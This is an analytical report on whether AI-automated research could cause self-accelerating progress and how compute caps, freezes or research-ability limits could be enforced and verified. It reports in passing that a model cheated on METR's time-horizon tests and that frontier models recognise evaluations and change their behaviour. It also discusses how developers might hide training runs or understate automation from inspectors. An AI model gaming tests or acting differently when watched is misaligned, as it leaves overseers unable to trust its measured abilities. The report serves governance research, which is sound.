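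As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly varies compute budgets in AI research. A METR study published in July comes close in some respects. METR had AI agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The agents had continuous access to four H100 machines and started from a version that trained in about 86 seconds. METR estimates that human contributors need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each further one percent improvement.

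In the six runs, two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no improvement that survived a second check. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real but modest gains. METR estimated that agents achieved more than people for the same money only on budgets of up to about $3,000 at best, and that people achieved more on larger ones. Experiments made up around 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs.

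That share may overstate how much the agents depended on experiments. METR attributes it partly to the set-up, in which the agents always had chips available and probably used them inefficiently. The runs did not vary the amount of compute, so they cannot show how much the agents would have achieved by thinking longer and testing less.

Repeating the study with several different limits on compute and on reasoning would give an estimate of σ for this task. This would take fairly little compute, since each trial needs less than two minutes of training, although researchers have to average many trials because the timing is noisy. Researchers could not use the result to choose between Whitfill and Wu's two models, because it would apply to a very small model that can be tested at full size. Choosing between them would require the same experiment on problems where a full-size test takes too much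 compute to repeat often.

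## Whether the improvement loop accelerates when compute is frozen

If compute stopped growing, AI systems could still find better methods, which would make the next AI researchers more productive or able to run on less compute. But each discovery leaves fewer easy ideas to find. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

### Returns to research

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, progress slows, because two researchers need three months to write six papers and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5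 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes a month and a half, later ones take less and less time, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

The dividing line between these cases is a doubling in the number of papers needed. Returns to research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If AI systems do all the research on fixed compute, and twice the efficiency means twice the research, then

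length of each doubling / length of the one before = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, and at r = 3, each takes 37 percent less time than the last.

Eth and Davidson guess that r is between 1 and 4, based on the past growth of software efficiency and of the research workforce. They lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware, because past researchers had growing compute, which let them run more experiments and look for algorithms at scales nobody had explored.

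Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) makes these corrections one at a time, though most of them are educated guesses. It starts from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and raises it to 4 to include gains in capability and post-training. It then lowers the figure to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would have no larger hardware to design for. A final correction, for the easy ideas that researchers will have used up before AI can do all the research, brings the median to 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The two corrections for frozen compute therefore lower the estimate by more than half, but the final median is still above one.

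Progress could still be fast with returns below one. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to the present yearly growth in AI capacity from software and hardware together. With returns slightly above one, progress would accelerate only gradually at first. At Forethought's median values, which also allow for researchers duplicating one another's work, each doubling initially takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before. The initial jump matters more, because the median assumption is that software progress becomes eight times faster once AI systems take over the research. Forethought estimates about a 60 percent chance of at least three years of AI progress in one year with no additional compute.

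### The strength of the core loop

Cunningham and colleagues apply a similar test to the present, when AI systems do only part of the research. They multiply three elasticities:

returns to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency

Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above one. The unit of capability is a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a published score that uses the Rosetta Stone paper's method.

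They set the returns to research at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the last term, so one percent more efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index. Progress keeps accelerating only if those 0.065 points increase research effort by more than one percent, or about 15 percent per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

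Their rough estimate of the actual productivity gain is 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded, whereas 15 percent would have made them about nine times as productive. At 9 percent, the product of the three elasticities is a little under 0.6.

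Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence for how research responds to capability. They think the fourfold figure, and therefore the 9 percent, is very likely too high. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity had doubled over the first 11 points and doubled again over the last five, each of the last five would have raised it by 15 percent. They expect the gain per point to be increasing and cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by people and by Claude. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the human researchers in 50 percent of cases, and Claude Mythos Preview did better in 64 percent in April 2026.

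The threshold also depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. If research effort triples each year, other published estimates of that rate give quite different results.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Returns to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

A value of 9 percent would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration at Epoch AI's 10-fold estimate, but far too low at the 1.5-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for small runs. The lower rates may be the better guide to a compute freeze, because developers would no longer get the gains that come from enlarging their runs. In the extreme case where C = min(A, T) × T, better methods eventually add nothing to capability, so the loop's strength falls to zero.

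OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1 percent or less. Cunningham and colleagues count the rise as evidence that AI has become much more valuable in research. But it may also mean that research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, in which case the returns to research are lower than they assumed.

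The size of the share would be more informative than its growth. A second method in the same paper estimates how strongly research responds to capability by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to inference for automated researchers by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3. By that estimate, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on such inference to reach 15 percent per point. If OpenAI's share had risen from 0.1 to 10 percent, and such inference also made up 10 percent of its research spending, each point would be worth only 1.5 to 3 percent. The factor is weak evidence because it combines two studies of different tasks and older models.

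Even if the loop passed the threshold, the acceleration might not last. Suppose two parts of a training run use equal amounts of compute and AI systems can improve only one of them. Reducing that part's compute use to zero would only double overall efficiency, and further progress would depend on the part that AI could not improve. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

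### Loops that run through revenue

The core loop needs no new chips, but AI companies also benefit from loops that do. More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for chips to train larger models and run more experiments and automated researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show that these loops' contributions add up, so progress can accelerate even if the core loop is too weak to accelerate it alone.

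Suppose the core loop contributes a little under 0.6. The loop through training compute would bring the total to one if each extra point on the index increased a company's spending on chips by about 7 percent. Nobody has measured how much a gain on the index increases that spending. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors fund most of their spending.

Each limit affects a different set of loops.

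| Limit | Core loop | Revenue buys training compute | Revenue buys chips for experiments and automated researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Continues | Stops when runs reach the legal maximum | Continues |
| Compute freeze | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| Research-ability limit | Weakens | Continues | Continues, with less research from AI |
| Research restriction | Stops | Continues | Produces no new training methods |

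If the 9 percent estimate is right, a compute freeze imposed today would prevent acceleration, because the core loop is too weak without new chips. The freeze would no longer be enough once the core loop's strength passed one. A research-ability limit could keep the core loop weak while regulators enforced it, but companies could still spend their revenue on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the core loop, so those loops might leave governments more time to react.

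Two other loops would continue under a freeze. Developers could still spend revenue on better training data, and more efficient inference would let the same chips run more automated researchers. The inference loop seems weak at present, since the agents in METR's NanoGPT study made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending.

### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

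Tadepalli objects to the usual growth models because they treat enough poor researchers as equivalent to one excellent one. Under those models, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks.

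Self-sustaining acceleration requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If capability lags, the tasks that only people can do slow the rest. If efficiency lags, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks without doing more total work. Each kind of progress therefore has its own returns ratio, and both ratios must be above one.

For efficiency, the calculation is simple. Tadepalli estimates that inference efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so

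efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

For capability, he starts from METR's finding that the time horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. He then uses the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that still requires people. Because the tasks are complements, shrinking the human-only share raises the maximum speed of research more than proportionally. This gives capability returns of 3.45, but the 60 percent figure depends on only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour would give capability returns of about 1.4.

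Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Both returns were above one in 49 percent of them. He warns that this share "is not the probability" of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the evidence and the data are too noisy for a precise forecast. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations. The 95 percent interval for returns to efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52, compared with 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

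Neither ratio contains the number of chips. In this model, halving the chips halves the work that automated researchers can do, which slows research but doesn't determine whether it accelerates. Efficiency gains of 2.5-fold a year would make up for the lost chips in about nine months, or somewhat longer because research would be slower in the meantime.

A compute freeze could still slow progress a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the chips used for research grew at that rate, the supply of automated labour would grow about eightfold a year, compared with 2.5-fold under a freeze. But if both returns were above one, research would eventually accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips.

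This conclusion depends on leaving out experimental compute, which Tadepalli acknowledges could be one of the biggest bottlenecks. If experiments and thinking are complements, a fixed number of experiments would limit research just as tasks that only people can do would. Counting experimental compute as part of research effort would also have raised his estimate of that effort's growth rate from 0.86 to about 1.15 and put the efficiency returns at 0.8. His model is therefore weak evidence that a compute freeze would fail to prevent acceleration.

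### How strict an ability limit would have to be

A research-ability limit could either slow the growth in the share of tasks that AI can do or set a fixed maximum for that share. Tadepalli doesn't analyse such limits, but his equations imply how strict each kind would have to be.

To bring capability returns down from 3.45 to one, a limit would have to slow capability growth by about 71 percent. On his figures, software improvements alone double the time horizon about every nine months, and the limit would have to lengthen that doubling time to about two years and eight months. A weaker limit would delay progress but might not prevent acceleration. A cut of less than 69 percent would leave the long-run acceleration unchanged, because efficiency would still have the lower returns.

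A fixed maximum would prevent self-sustaining acceleration at any level below complete automation, because the remaining human tasks would limit total research while new ideas kept getting harder to find. With a fixed human staff and unlimited automated labour,

maximum research effort = (1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(−1 / (1 − σ))

in multiples of what the people could do alone. Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61, which he took from a model of automation across the economy because nobody has measured it for AI research. His range runs from 0 to 0.83.

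| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 | 59 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 | 62 | About 13,000 |

A maximum of 50 percent would therefore be a strong restriction at the central value, while a maximum of 80 percent would allow 62 times the human-only research effort. Progress would speed up by less than effort increases, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. With Forethought's allowance for this, progress would be about three times as fast at 50 percent and 12 times as fast at 80 percent. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies should commit not to develop, without special precautions, systems that would speed up software progress beyond some threshold, such as five times the recent pace. At σ = 0.61, only the 50 percent maximum would keep progress below a fivefold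 threshold.

The number of chips would affect how close research came to its maximum. Suppose automated researchers supplied nine times as much labour as the human staff. At σ = 0.61, research effort would be 4.2 times the human-only level if AI could do half the tasks, and 9.2 times if it could do 80 percent. Halving the number of chips would reduce these figures to 3.6 and 5.5, losses of 15 and 40 percent. In this model, limits on compute have more effect when AI can do more of the research.

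The 71 percent figure applies only to the share of tasks. Tadepalli counts better work on a task AI can already do as a gain in efficiency, even if the AI becomes better than any person at choosing research directions. A legal limit based on how well models do research would therefore slow gains in both efficiency and capability, and efficiency is much closer to the threshold.

He proposes limiting efficiency progress. At his central estimate, cutting it by about 6 percent would bring the returns down to one and rule out self-sustaining acceleration, however fast capability improved. At the top of his 95 percent interval, the cut would have to be 60 percent. A regulator would have to know how fast efficiency was growing, which is the largest source of uncertainty in his results. The limit would also restrict ordinary work on making models cheaper to run, whether people or AI systems did it,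 so it might resemble a research restriction more than a research-ability limit.

### A forecast that depends on growing compute

Whitfill and colleagues assume nearly the opposite. Their main model treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Their comparison of models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families supports the assumed link between training compute and capability. Models trained with ten times the compute had horizons about 2.8 times as long, although the relationship flattened somewhat among the largest models. The comparison doesn't test the assumption about experimental compute.

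The forecast is based on OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, which imply slower growth from about 2028. Models would reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute kept growing at its past rate. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress toward them comes after compute growth slows. If the flattening among large models is real, the delays are longer. For example, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability would be seven years instead of two.

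Accounting for human researchers changes the results only slightly. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would reduce the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. By the same arithmetic, a compute freeze would eventually reduce the time horizon's growth by about 90 percent.

Efficiency growth would slow gradually after a freeze. Suppose efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year beforehand, and discovery responded to effort as strongly as Whitfill and colleagues and Forethought assume. Under the main model, annual growth would fall to about twofold after one year and 1.4-fold after three. Efficiency would improve about sevenfold over the three years, compared with 43-fold at the original rate.

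A compute cap would have a smaller effect. If training compute stopped growing but developers kept adding chips for experiments, the time horizon would still grow at about half its former rate. A research-ability limit would have no effect in this model, because AI labour contributes nothing.

Because the model rules out self-sustaining acceleration from the start, its long delays cannot show that a compute freeze would prevent one.

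## Which limit inspectors could verify

A developer that obeys a limit may fall behind rivals that secretly break it. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause frontier development worldwide that outsiders could verify. The company thought a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Supporters of compute caps claim that inspectors could verify a cap more easily than a research-ability limit. Whether they are right depends on what inspectors would observe, when, who could observe it, and how large the errors would be.

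| Limit | What inspectors observe | When | Who can observe it | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Chips, running time and the planned size of a run | Before, during and after training | The developer, on-site inspectors and, in part, outsiders | Undeclared chips; disputes over what to count |
| Limit on what a model can do | Scores on research tasks | After training | The developer and testers with access to the model | Choice of tasks, scoring and prompting |
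| Limit on how a developer uses a model | Job logs, computing accounts and permissions | While the research is going on | The developer and evaluators inside the company | Misclassified work; missing records |

### Counting the operations

A developer chooses a model's size and the amount of training data before a run starts, so it can calculate the FLOP in advance. For a Transformer, the usual approximation is

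training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector can check such a figure against the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × peak speed × running time × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. Meta's run used 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, each of which can perform about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At full speed that would be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly three times the first figure. The two agree if the chips ran at about 35 percent of peak, which is plausible for a run of that size. An inspector could therefore calculate a maximum from the chip-hours alone, and could get close to the true number if the utilization were also known.

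MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a companion to the institute's draft treaty, gives the main reason to limit FLOP as the regulator's ability to refuse permission before training begins. MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, and by then the model may be impossible to contain.

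Defining training compute in law is a bigger problem than calculating it. A law has to say which stages of development count, which is disputed, and how to treat different number formats. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an inspector who doesn't know which format was used may misestimate the compute by a factor of two.

Compute used after pre-training is harder to track, because anyone with a copy of the model can continue post-training it. MIRI's thresholds prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOP, even for models trained before the agreement. If several companies fine-tuned the same open model one after another, inspectors would have to trace the copies and decide which companies' operations to add together.

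A cap still works despite modest errors in counting compute. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year, a threefold error changes when legal models reach a given capability by only one year. But even with a perfect count, inspectors wouldn't know how good a legal model was at research. MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train an automated AI researcher. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then jumped well above chance, although some researchers attribute such jumps to the way the tests are scored. The article recommends using a compute threshold to decide which models need closer scrutiny, not as the final measure of danger.

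### Finding and watching the chips

Large training runs use thousands of specialized chips, which come from a few suppliers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could ignore most ordinary processors and most graphics chips not meant for data centers, and count the rest by visiting the sites that house them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes looking for undeclared sites by combining suppliers' records, satellite and infrared images, news reports and social media posts with inspections of suspicious buildings. Inspectors could also check a data center's design during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities, to make sure the building has no hidden rooms.

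These methods detect large clusters much more easily than small ones. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is hard to hide from an electricity company or an infrared camera. Sixteen draw up to about 11 kilowatts.

At a declared site, the same chips can serve customers legally or carry out an illegal training run, so inspectors have to tell the two apart. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have inspectors continuously measure power, heat and network traffic. It also discusses possible restrictions on the connections between chips. Chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, whereas separate copies of a model answering customers have little need to communicate.

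Inspectors can also have the developer declare what its chips did, then rerun a sample of that work and compare the results. This can confirm that the declared work took place, but inspectors also have to account for the rest of the chips' time to rule out undeclared work.

Stricter caps are harder to verify because they require more precise accounting. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be 8 percent of the site's annual work, but a run of 10^24 FLOP would be only 0.08 percent. To rule out a single run of the smaller size by accounting alone, inspectors would have to explain more than 99.9 percent of what the chips did. The task may still be possible, because network measurements could reveal a run that the accounts had missed.

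### The smallest cluster that matters

MIRI's proposal prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring from 10^22 FLOP, and it would monitor clusters from a size of 16 H100s. At full theoretical speed, 16 H100s perform 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second, so

time to reach 10^24 FLOP = 10^24 / (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 730 days

Real training runs don't reach full speed. At 40 percent utilization, the same run would take five years.

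| FLOP | Role in MIRI's proposal | 16 H100s at full speed | At 40 percent utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins | 7 days | 18 days |
| 10^23 | Maximum for post-training | 73 days | 6 months |
| 10^24 | Maximum for a training run | 2 years | 5 years |

MIRI uses the 730-day figure and notes that a run that long would be unprecedented and might be detected. A cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could therefore hardly break the main limit by itself, even if 8-bit arithmetic halved the time.

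The calculation assumes that inspectors would find every cluster above that size, but MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. At 40 percent utilization, 100 undetected chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in under ten months, and 1,000 would reach it in 29 days. MIRI also notes that 100,000 chips are much easier to notice than 1,000.

The lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, is harder to enforce because 16 chips could pass it in less than three weeks. MIRI wants monitors to check that runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP use only algorithms from before the agreement, so inspecting computing would also help enforce the research restriction. Nobody would check runs below 10^22 FLOP, and MIRI describes this choice as a gamble that illegal research wouldn't make such small runs dangerous.

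Advances in distributed training make all these estimates less reliable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that developers might combine small clusters for a large run, so inspectors could no longer exclude a site because it had few chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects monitoring of specialized AI chips to fail in the extreme case where training is spread over thousands of consumer devices.

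### The number of models above a threshold

Inspectors also need to know how many models they must examine. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models would exceed the thresholds then in European and American rules. They projected that computing for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, estimated how much of it would go into training released models, and divided that amount among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

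| Threshold | Models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The number of new models above a fixed compute threshold rises every year. If the threshold instead moves with the largest training run, covering every model that uses at least a tenth of that run's compute, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year.

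These forecasts assume that no law caps training runs. An effective cap would prevent new models above the maximum, but inspectors would still have to supervise developers able to exceed it. A cap would also remove the advantage of a threshold that moves with the largest training run, because once that run stopped growing, the threshold would stay fixed and models would accumulate between it and the cap.

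In the data, each tenfold range of model size received about ten times as much total computing as the range below it, which implies that each range contained a similar number of models. A regulator that lowered a threshold tenfold would therefore bring in roughly as many models as the range just above the old threshold contained. The real increase would be greater, because the database includes only notable models and misses many small ones.

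Counts of released models also omit those that companies keep for themselves. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended between July and October 2026. If the rule aims to slow recursive improvement, inspectors have to check models before release, because a developer can use a model for research as soon as it is trained.

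### Testing what a model can do

To verify a limit on research ability, inspectors would test a finished model on research tasks. The result depends heavily on how they score the test. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol, but the model often cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95 percent interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 | 5–40 |
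| Discarded | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 | Outside the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. If a law prohibited models with a horizon above 24 hours, GPT‑5.6 Sol would be legal only under the first method, and even that method's interval extends well above the limit. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes more than four doublings, or about 20 months of progress at METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days.

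Longer tasks might make the measurement more precise, but they are expensive to create. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Tests also quickly become too easy for new models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered it fifteen months later.

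*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) examines what tests of a model's research ability can reveal about automated research. Most of these tests cover software engineering, and few cover choosing research ideas or planning long projects. Test questions may have leaked into a model's training data, which would raise its score. The score also depends on the software that lets the model use tools and work through a task.

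A low score doesn't prove that a model is a weak researcher, since the testers may have prompted it badly or given it poor tools. Chan and colleagues also warn that frontier models increasingly recognize tests and change their behaviour. A research-ability limit would make scores even less reliable, because developers, who normally try to get the highest possible score, would benefit from a low one. Under a compute cap, developers would have the same incentive to understate their training compute, but inspectors could compare the claim with a physical stock of chips.

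Deciding which ability to test is also a problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports a survey of 25 AI researchers, many of whom doubted that anyone could define effective limits on automated research. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk it is meant to prevent. Inspectors can consistently apply a limit on one well-defined task, but a model might exceed that limit without being able to do research, or do research without exceeding it.

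### Measuring automation at a laboratory

Some measures are based on what AI does inside a company rather than on artificial tests. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* puts the share at under 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI leads, meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

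The level a cap applies to matters as much as the measurement. More than 90 percent of the work in the index was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. If a law capped AI's share of research at 50 percent, Anthropic would be far over the cap if the law counted work at AL3 or above, but far under it if the law counted only work at AL4 or above.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal documents, and says it used its own models to make the ratings. Outsiders would need the same records to check whether another judge would give similar ratings. The index also measures use, so it could fall because a company assigned its models less work, even if the models had become better researchers.

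Anthropic's safety policy contains a separate test, which concerns the speed of progress and not who does the work. Its threshold, as Chan and colleagues report, is the compression of two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. To apply such a test, an evaluator compares two growth rates:

acceleration = current yearly gain in capability / yearly gain in the reference period

The measured acceleration must stay near twofold long enough to show a sustained change and not one unusually good model. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on access to internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader estimate was about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3. METR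 attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but considered that share very uncertain.

Both ranges include values above and below two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Her interpretation is reasonable, but METR's reference period was March 2024 to October 2025, not 2018 to 2024. METR also says that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. It adds that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check.

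The estimate also depended on the choice of models. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got a higher figure mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. In informal staff polls, employees estimated that Anthropic's strongest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity doesn't translate directly into the company's progress.

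An evaluator can measure an acceleration only after it has lasted for some time. A regulator could use the result to tighten limits on the next model, but not to decide, before training, whether the developer should train the current one.

### Inspecting use where ability is uncertain

Supporters of research-ability limits can reply that enforcing a rule about how a model is used doesn't require measuring its research ability. To enforce Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, an inspector needs to know when the new model became available and whether anyone used it for capabilities research during the next 14 days.

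Computer systems already produce much of the evidence inspectors would need. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Software checked every action before an agent carried it out. In more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one action in 47,000. A second system reviewed activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Only about 50 of those went to people, Mint reports.

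These systems look for dangerous behaviour rather than breaches of a research rule, but they show that a company can record its agents' work in detail and that inspectors would need software to search the records. To enforce a waiting period, that software would have to identify the model behind each job and decide whether the job was capabilities work.

Of the 14 measures that Chan and colleagues propose for automated research, several use records that companies already have or could collect.

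| Measure | What the company would report | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of computing | FLOP used for training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Companies may classify work differently |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of all R&D spending | Chip prices and larger training runs also change it |
| Permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval | Staff may ignore the rules or approve requests automatically |
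| High-stakes decisions | How AI contributed to decisions such as starting a large run | Staff judge the contribution themselves |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on research and on reviewing AI output | Time isn't a measure of quality or effort |

The capital share can be misleading on its own. Suppose a company spends $700 million on computing for research and $300 million on staff and other costs, a capital share of 70 percent. If computing became 50 percent more expensive, the share would rise to 78 percent without any more automation. It would help to also look at how computing is distributed, since a real shift toward automated research should increase the part used by internal agents.

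Chan and colleagues point out that most of these measures show automation only after it has happened. Also, if one human task, such as choosing the direction of research, was still holding back the rest of the work, automating it could greatly accelerate research but barely change the measures.

Companies would collect most of the data themselves and might understate automation for fear of government intervention. If a site's declared training, experiments, customer service and internal research used much less computing than its chips could have provided, an inspector could ask what else was running. Verifying a limit on use therefore requires much of the same hardware monitoring as a compute cap, plus access to the company's internal records.

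Interviews are another source of evidence, but they become less informative as employees hand over more work to AI. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that he barely looks at raw code anymore. They propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors choose an important experiment or modification and question the team responsible, which has to explain it without AI assistance. The team would need a deep understanding of the design and of how the code behaves, but wouldn't have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field understands. If the team failed, it would have to stop work that depended on the experiment or modification until it had corrected the problem.

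Such an audit has a clear consequence, unlike the figures that companies publish. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both report measures of automation but haven't proposed values that would trigger a limit. However, the audit tests only whether people understand the research, so a laboratory could pass every audit while its research accelerated. Auditors would also examine only a sample, so they would be more likely to find widespread failures than a single concealed project.

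### Access by late 2026

By November 2026, outside evaluators had examined automated research inside at least one leading company, but on terms the company set. METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October, had information on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no payment for such work, although the companies provide access and tokens. METR had earlier tested Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents.

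This access revealed that progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, The Indian Express reports. Inspectors of a compute cap who watched only the size of training runs would therefore have missed it.

It also revealed weaknesses in what Anthropic had told the public. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the automated research section of the company's February risk report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, to the sample size and wording of a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded in November that Anthropic's next public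 risk report, from August, "overall understates" the acceleration then under way.

Outsiders could check little of METR's own work. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and Infobae reports that it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Any inspection of research methods faces this problem, because publishing the evidence could speed up the activity that the inspectors want to limit. A training FLOP total reveals much less, but companies treat that as sensitive too, and many stopped publishing it in 2024.

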